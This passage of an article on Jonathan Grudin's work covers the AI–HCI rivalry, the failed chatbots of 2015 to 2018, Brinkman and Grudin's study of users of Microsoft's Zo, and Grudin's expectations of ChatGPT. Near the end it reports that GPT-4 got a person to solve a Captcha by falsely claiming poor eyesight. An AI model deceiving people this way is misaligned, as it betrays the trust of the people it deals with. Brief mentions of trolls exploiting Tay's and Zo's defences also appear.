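Cheaper computers explain the growth more directly, and much of the evidence is in Grudin's own histories. As prices fell, companies began selling to people without technical training, who could refuse to buy. IBM was preparing its personal computer in 1980 when several cognitive psychologists joined one of its research groups to study how people used software. Companies would have needed this research whether AI was doing well or badly. Competition for students and faculty posts may still have affected the pace of growth. Grudin reports that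 the number of HCI graduate students rose in the 1990s as the number in AI fell, but he gives no figures.

If Haigh is right, one of the two long winters never happened. ACM's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh thinks any cuts fell mostly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, while AI spread to many other universities.

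Haigh mainly counts people while Grudin mainly looks at funding, so both could be right about the 1970s. Membership of an ACM group is also an uncertain measure of a field's health. Grudin notes that membership of both the AI and HCI groups later declined even though the number of faculty and students in these areas had increased substantially. But a near tripling of membership in five years is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was losing its students to HCI. If Haigh is right, AI was also growing when the HCI laboratories formed.

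Grudin and Haigh agree about the 1990s. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh finds that total attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, but he finds no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. HCI also advanced in teaching without displacing AI. A model curriculum that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published in 1991 made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student and gave them nine lecture hours, about as many as HCI.

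### A quarrel about design

In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Henry Lieberman of MIT explained the rivalry as a disagreement about how to make computers easier to use. His article, *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (Lieberman, 2009), hardly mentions money. AI researchers wanted the machine to work out what a person was trying to do. HCI researchers preferred direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, such as icons, and see the result. Many HCI researchers thought AI was unreliable, and many AI researchers thought interfaces were cosmetic. Lieberman considered both views unjustified.

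AI researchers often built interfaces hastily because they were more interested in the algorithm. Users disliked the results, and both they and funders then rejected the idea of AI in interfaces. Lieberman thought this unfair, since the first commercial window systems had also failed and nobody had given up on windows. Ben Shneiderman, a leading HCI researcher, had objected in 1989 that AI made interfaces less predictable. Lieberman replied that ordinary software was already unpredictable, and asked whether anyone could say exactly where Microsoft Word would put a picture.

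This explains why the fields remained apart whether money was plentiful or scarce, which competition for money doesn't explain. CHI never fully embraced speech recognition or natural language, even in the 1980s when both were well funded. A designer who has seen such systems fail in tests has a reason to avoid them regardless of who is paying. Lieberman says much less about why each field grew when it did. Grudin also emphasizes differences in goals and methods, so the two disagree mainly about how much the rivalry for resources contributed to the separation.

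### Convergence, and another winter

In 2009 both writers expected the fields to come together. Grudin thought cheap computing had removed the main obstacle, because machine learning now ran on ordinary PCs and on servers that anyone could reach through a browser. CHI researchers usually take up a technology once it is widely used. Graphical interfaces had existed since the early 1960s, but CHI turned to them only after they sold well in 1985. He therefore expected AI to keep moving into the mainstream of CHI, and called greater contact between the fields "all but inevitable". He worried mainly about where they would meet, because conferences had become very selective and many HCI researchers had moved from computer science departments to information schools.

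Some HCI researchers do not see AI's move into CHI as a happy convergence. In *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) use Grudin's seasons to argue that HCI is now enduring a winter while AI flourishes. They cite two papers from the 2025 CHI conference. Chen and Li's paper is about a sharp decline in the "disruptiveness" of HCI research. Pang and colleagues review the "LLM-ification" of CHI, meaning the spread of research on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. Hornbæk and colleagues also mention widespread frustration among computer users and products that flopped, such as Apple's Vision Pro headset.

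The spread of LLM research is what Grudin predicted in 2009, yet Hornbæk and colleagues count it as a symptom of an HCI winter. It could be one if it crowds out other HCI research, but it could equally mean that HCI researchers are studying what people now use. Hornbæk and colleagues' other signs concern the influence of HCI papers and the quality of products. They give no figures for HCI's grants, students or jobs, which would be the most direct evidence that AI is taking HCI's resources.

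Funding has also changed. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh contrasts the mostly academic, government-funded AI of the twentieth century with today's mostly commercial, investor-funded AI. In the periods Grudin described, governments mostly funded AI and companies mostly funded CHI. Technology companies now spend heavily on AI, so the two fields may compete more directly for industry money and jobs than they did then. A commercial crash could also hurt academic AI. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the present boom with the expert systems boom of the 1980s and argues that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

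Hornbæk and colleagues expect a new summer for HCI when AI development stagnates and attention shifts from models to applications. AI had not stagnated by December 2026, but their proposal doesn't depend on it doing so. They want HCI courses to cover systems that respond unpredictably and act on their own, so that students can build AI that people like and use.

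## Chatbots and generative AI, 2018 to the present

In 2018, while Grudin was still at Microsoft, he and his team built a chatbot that failed. He mentions it only briefly, five years later, and doesn't say what it was for. Other companies' chatbots were failing too, and he and Richard Jacques wrote about the subject in *Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a paper for the CHI conference. A humbot is a chatbot backed by people who take over the requests it can't handle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can.

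Grudin and Jacques sorted conversational programs by breadth (how many subjects they cover) and depth (how far they can pursue one). Grudin's *ChatGPT and Chat History* (2023) also gives the typical session length, counted in exchanges of one remark and one reply. Intelligent assistants such as Siri and Alexa are broad but shallow, and a session lasts one to three exchanges. Task-focused chatbots do one narrow job in more depth, such as taking a pizza order, and a session lasts three to seven exchanges. Virtual companions will discuss anything, and a session lasts from ten to hundreds of exchanges.

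The companions range from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist of 1965, to ChatGPT. Grudin also, confusingly, calls them "AGIs", by which he means programs in the tradition of ELIZA that take on any topic, not machines with human-level intelligence. Other researchers have used the classification. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), for example, focuses on companions and assistants because they come closest to free-flowing human conversation.

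### The chatbot boom of 2015 to 2018

Siri caused a sensation in 2011, but after a few years voice assistants had stopped improving much. They could play music, set alarms and report the weather, but they couldn't book a trip. In August 2015 Facebook announced M, a chatbot inside its Messenger service that would handle purchases, travel and restaurant reservations. Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and LINE soon offered tools for building chatbots, and by the end of 2017 developers had built around a million.

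Grudin calls several chatbot projections by Gartner, a research firm, "hopelessly exaggerated". In 2016 Gartner forecast that 80% of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020. It also expected more than half of businesses to spend more on bots than on mobile apps by 2021. In 2017 it forecast that chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions by 2022.

Facebook's M had never been fully automatic. People completed the requests that weren't routine. Facebook hoped to collect these exceptions and automate them, but there were too many. It released M to a small number of people in 2017 and shut it down in January 2018. Companies that bought chatbot tools had a similar problem. One customer wanted to replace low-paid employees and was unhappy to learn that the chatbot would still need people to back it up and highly paid engineers to maintain it. Buyers of expert systems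 had learned the same thing in the 1980s.

Grudin describes three chatbots that seemed to him perfectly matched to their tasks but have all closed. An airline withdrew its check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, because so many users abused it sexually. The second chatbot had endorsements from small businesses but gained customers too slowly to pay for its staff. The team behind the third worked for years to automate the exceptions in a single task, then couldn't find a large enough market.

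Grudin admits that the evidence is anecdotal, because companies rarely discuss their failures and the platform owners control the figures on adoption. Some chatbots did survive, notably where customers had no alternative. This fits his older idea of discretionary use, since a company can keep a poor chatbot going if customers have to use it. In *Conversational agents*, Jacques, Gerber, Grudin and colleagues proposed that it was time to assess what researchers had learned from the wave of chatbots.

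### What people wanted from Zo

Microsoft was also building virtual companions. It released Tay in 2016, and a coordinated group of trolls exploited gaps in its defences to make it produce racist and sexually explicit remarks. Microsoft took it down after sixteen hours. Later that year the company launched Zo, which it presented as a quirky 21-year-old woman. More than a million people talked to Zo before Microsoft retired it in 2019.

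Zo's engineers had collected more than 80 million remarks and replies from public forums. When a user typed something, the program, which was not an LLM, searched for similar remarks, ranked them and returned the reply to one of them. Other parts of the program gave stock answers to common questions, ran games, and deflected forbidden subjects. Zo kept only a few keywords from earlier in a conversation, so one reply could express adoration for a musician and a later one hatred for the same musician.

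In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), Grudin and his Microsoft colleague Donald Brinkman examined why people talked to Zo. They took the complete logs of 2,000 people who had used Zo between October 2016 and October 2017, 500 from each of four services: Facebook Messenger, Kik, GroupMe and GroupMe's direct messages. Seven analysts and two programme managers first read 100 logs, wrote a card describing each user, and grouped the cards on a whiteboard. They also made personas, a technique Grudin had studied in work on Windows. From this work they identified seven motivations, which they divided into 18 sub-motivations.

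Three judges then read each person's full log, and each judge chose one motivation for that person. If they disagreed, the team added judges one at a time, up to seven, until three agreed. For 133 people (6.6%), no three judges agreed. Another 26% had tried Zo so briefly that the team classed them as uninterested and left them out of the shares below. The other columns are averages per person.

| Motivation | Share of interested users | Sessions | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges |
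|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 16.7% | 3.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72.2 |
| Skills (games and other set features) | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40.0 |
| Adult (sexual or romantic) | 10.1% | 5.1 | 24.1 | 90.2 |
| Companionship | 9.2% | 8.8 | 18.5 | 127.0 |
| Abuse | 4% | 4.6 | 12.3 | 46.0 |

The figure for Abuse comes from the paper's text. The table gives 10.1%, the same as for Adult, which would make the shares add up to about 105%. The text also ranks Companionship third for exchanges per session, but the table puts it fourth, behind Testing as well as Adult and Trolling.

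The few people looking for company came back most often and talked most in total. The 5.1% of interested users who wanted a friend averaged 12.2 sessions. The 2.1% who treated Zo as a girlfriend, sometimes even shopping for wedding rings, averaged 40.4 exchanges per session. Smaller groups told Zo about depression or bullying, or asked what to do about a boy in class. Users who confided their feelings often reacted badly when Zo contradicted itself or seemed unkind, while those who wanted advice tended to overlook its mistakes.

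The creative team had relied heavily on skills, releasing a new one every week and promoting it on social media. But people who came mainly for skills used Zo least, and others were annoyed when a game started by accident. These findings suggest that the developers had misjudged what most users wanted, the kind of mistake Grudin had described in 1988. The figures don't show that skills drove anyone away, because, as Brinkman and Grudin point out, people who liked Zo less may simply have preferred games.

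### Long conversations and uncertain motives

Brinkman and Grudin also found that people who had very long conversations with Zo didn't keep coming back. The top tenth of users by exchanges per session had fewer sessions, and the top tenth by number of sessions had shorter ones. In his 2023 article, Grudin says that people who talked for hours "burned out", perhaps because Zo remembered nothing the next day about the passions and dreams they had described.

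That may be right, but some of the pattern could come from how averages work. A person who had one three-hour session and never returned has a very high average, while someone with fifty sessions is unlikely to come close, because the short ones lower the average. Ranking people by average session length will therefore tend to pick out those with few sessions, even if long conversations discourage nobody from returning. The would-be boyfriends also don't fit the pattern, since they had the longest sessions and still averaged 10.2 of them.

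The motivations are educated guesses, because nobody asked the users why they were talking to Zo. The logs didn't include ages either, so Brinkman and Grudin relied on what people wrote when they described many of the lonely users as young. A single label per person also can't capture how conversations changed. Nearly everyone began by testing the program, trolls hid their purpose while they looked for weaknesses, and some friendly conversations turned romantic.

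The first three judges agreed in only 20% of cases, and 30% of cases needed six or seven judges. Three votes out of seven are not a majority, although the paper calls them one. If seven people picked among seven motivations at random, at least three would choose the same one about 44% of the time. The judges did far better than chance overall, so the categories describe something real, but many individual labels are weak.

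Brinkman and Grudin also cite the groups' different vocabularies as evidence, with the word "sex" dominating one and affectionate terms another. But the judges had sorted people by reading those same words, which weakens this evidence. The sample was balanced across services, periods and levels of use, so each group's share of it may differ from its share of all Zo users.

The logs give firmer evidence of how much work it took to keep Zo presentable. More than 900 trolls from the message boards 4chan and 8chan once attacked it for six days, sending almost 200,000 posts. Staff noticed because the word "Tay" suddenly grew in a display of common terms. The list of words and phrases that triggered a defence grew to more than 100,000 entries, and many, such as "shoot" and "weed", also had innocent uses. When Zo began offering a helpline to people who mentioned suicide, trolls faked distress to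 send emergency services on false calls, and Microsoft had to withdraw the feature. The work affected the mental health of some of the employees who did it.

### What Grudin expected of ChatGPT

Grudin wrote *ChatGPT and Chat History* for the magazine *IEEE Computer* in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. He found the new programs impressive, said that prediction was impossible, and asked which of the problems that had made earlier chatbots fail would return.

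Hype was one problem. ELIZA, Siri and M had each impressed people at first and then disappointed them, with only small improvements afterwards. Revenue was another problem. Alexa had run up large losses, and Zo never found a source of income. Many of the companies that did make money sold tools to other developers. Grudin thought OpenAI differed from early AI in one important way. Early AI had depended on government money, whereas OpenAI had raised billions from investors, which gave it time to solve its other problems.

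Grudin thought accuracy would be a harder problem for ChatGPT than for earlier chatbots, which had not been presented as reliable sources. Asked who Sylvia Plath was, ELIZA could ask whether she reminded the user of their mother, and Zo could change the subject to its yellow hat. A program that competes with search engines can't evade questions this way, and users soon tire of reading "I don't know." Search engines list sites for readers to judge, but an LLM gives the answer itself, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. Users would have to learn where it was likely to make things up, and he feared that many students wouldn't be able to.

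Grudin also noted that LLMs had no model of the person using them. People speak differently to a six-year-old than to a professor, but users of an LLM would have to describe themselves again in every conversation. Storing what they said would help, but privacy law restricts the collection of personal information, and a spouse's lawyer might obtain the record in a divorce.

In the Zo paper, Brinkman and Grudin also raise the possibility that companies were making their chatbots too dull. After some alarming early conversations, companies had trained them to insist that they had no feelings or opinions. Brinkman and Grudin suggest that a friendlier chatbot might attract more people, even if it was not the most advanced. But they had also seen how small design decisions changed users' behaviour, and they don't claim to know how a company should use that influence.

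### Risk and general intelligence

Grudin doesn't dismiss the idea that AI could turn malevolent ("we don't want that"), but he writes that the first threats will come from "malevolent people armed with it" or from people whose intentions differ from the developers'. A former colleague who fought phishing and spam told him that attackers were already using ChatGPT to overwhelm existing defences. Grudin thinks developers with good intentions don't naturally imagine such uses.

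Grudin thinks the most important task is to identify consequences that nobody has thought of yet, because digital technology now spreads too quickly for people to wait and see. Events in his career gave him reasons to think so, including a banned school survey and trolls who exploited a suicide helpline.

The 2024 paper says generative AI is "unlikely to take control of the world". It raises concerns about fluent scams, faked videos, and organisations that might plant disinformation in the text used to train future models.

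In its closing pages, Brinkman and Grudin ask whether the singularity, the point at which AI races ahead of human intelligence, would solve the problems of conversational programs. They accept that if AGI arrives, these problems "could melt away". To gauge how close it is, they use an old theory that the human brain has reptilian, mammalian and human layers, though they concede that scientists came to see the theory as oversimplified. In their view, LLMs were at the reptile stage, answering quickly and confidently without reflecting or learning. Developers were adding some memory and reflection for particular subjects, but had to do so separately for each project. The human level would require advanced reasoning and values, and they considered the AI of the time "nowhere near it".

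Grudin doesn't say AGI is impossible, and he gives no date for it. Some of what he finds missing in AI is moral. The paper's example is GPT-4, which persuaded someone online to solve a Captcha (a test that keeps programs off websites) by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. This example doesn't fit well with his view that the first threats will come from malevolent users, because the lie didn't require one.

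He has continued to teach and speak on these subjects since leaving Microsoft. At the 2023 CHI conference he gave a course called *HCI History and Today's Opportunities*. At CHI 2024 he and Brinkman taught another, on the path from ELIZA to generative AI. The conference's *Accepted Courses* (2024) lists it with their study of "an LLM predecessor". In June 2025 he, Lewis and Glassman presented *A Research Agenda for HCI and Generative AI* at a workshop in Wisconsin, according to the HCIC (2025) programme.

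### How his doubts have held up

In June 2025 OpenAI said that its revenue had reached a rate of $10 billion a year, but the company was still spending more than it earned. Grudin was right that high costs would be a problem, but conversation has been much easier to sell than Zo's history suggested.

The most pessimistic calculation in the 2024 paper was probably wrong when it appeared. Brinkman and Grudin write that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, had sold 20 million subscriptions at $5, bringing in $100 million a year. At that rate, they say, Microsoft would need over a century to recover its $13 billion investment. The division is correct, at 130 years, but the revenue figure is right only if $5 is the price for a whole year. If it was a monthly price, revenue would be $1.2 billion a year and Microsoft would recover the investment in about 11 years. The calculation also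 assumes that a new product's sales would never grow, and it sets one product's revenue against the whole investment.

The 2024 paper predicted that privacy law and business confidentiality would keep companies from retaining conversations, and suggested that users might store an autobiography to attach to each session. But OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to users' past chats in April 2025. This has worsened the privacy problem Grudin described, because courts can now demand more stored information.

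Chatbots have become much more reliable but still fall short of what Grudin asked for. In 2023 he thought it promising that Bing's chatbot had begun to add web references to its answers, and other chatbots now do the same. They still give some wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty, so users can't always tell which answers to trust.

The comparison with reptiles no longer fits well. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, reaching the gold-medal standard. A system that could only react quickly, without reflection, would solve few such problems. The result has no bearing on the other half of Grudin's comparison, which concerned values.

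Brinkman and Grudin expected few people to want a romance with ChatGPT or Bard, and saw an opening for other companies to build sympathetic companions. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a paper on AI companions, reviews research in which general-purpose chatbots also become sources of personal connection. It doesn't establish how many users feel this way, so Brinkman and Grudin's expectation could still be correct. But the research complicates Grudin's three categories, because companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying systems, and the same program may write code for one person and comfort another. Breadth, depth and length of conversation no longer separate the two, and *A Life of Its Own* distinguishes companions by their purpose and by how people set them up.
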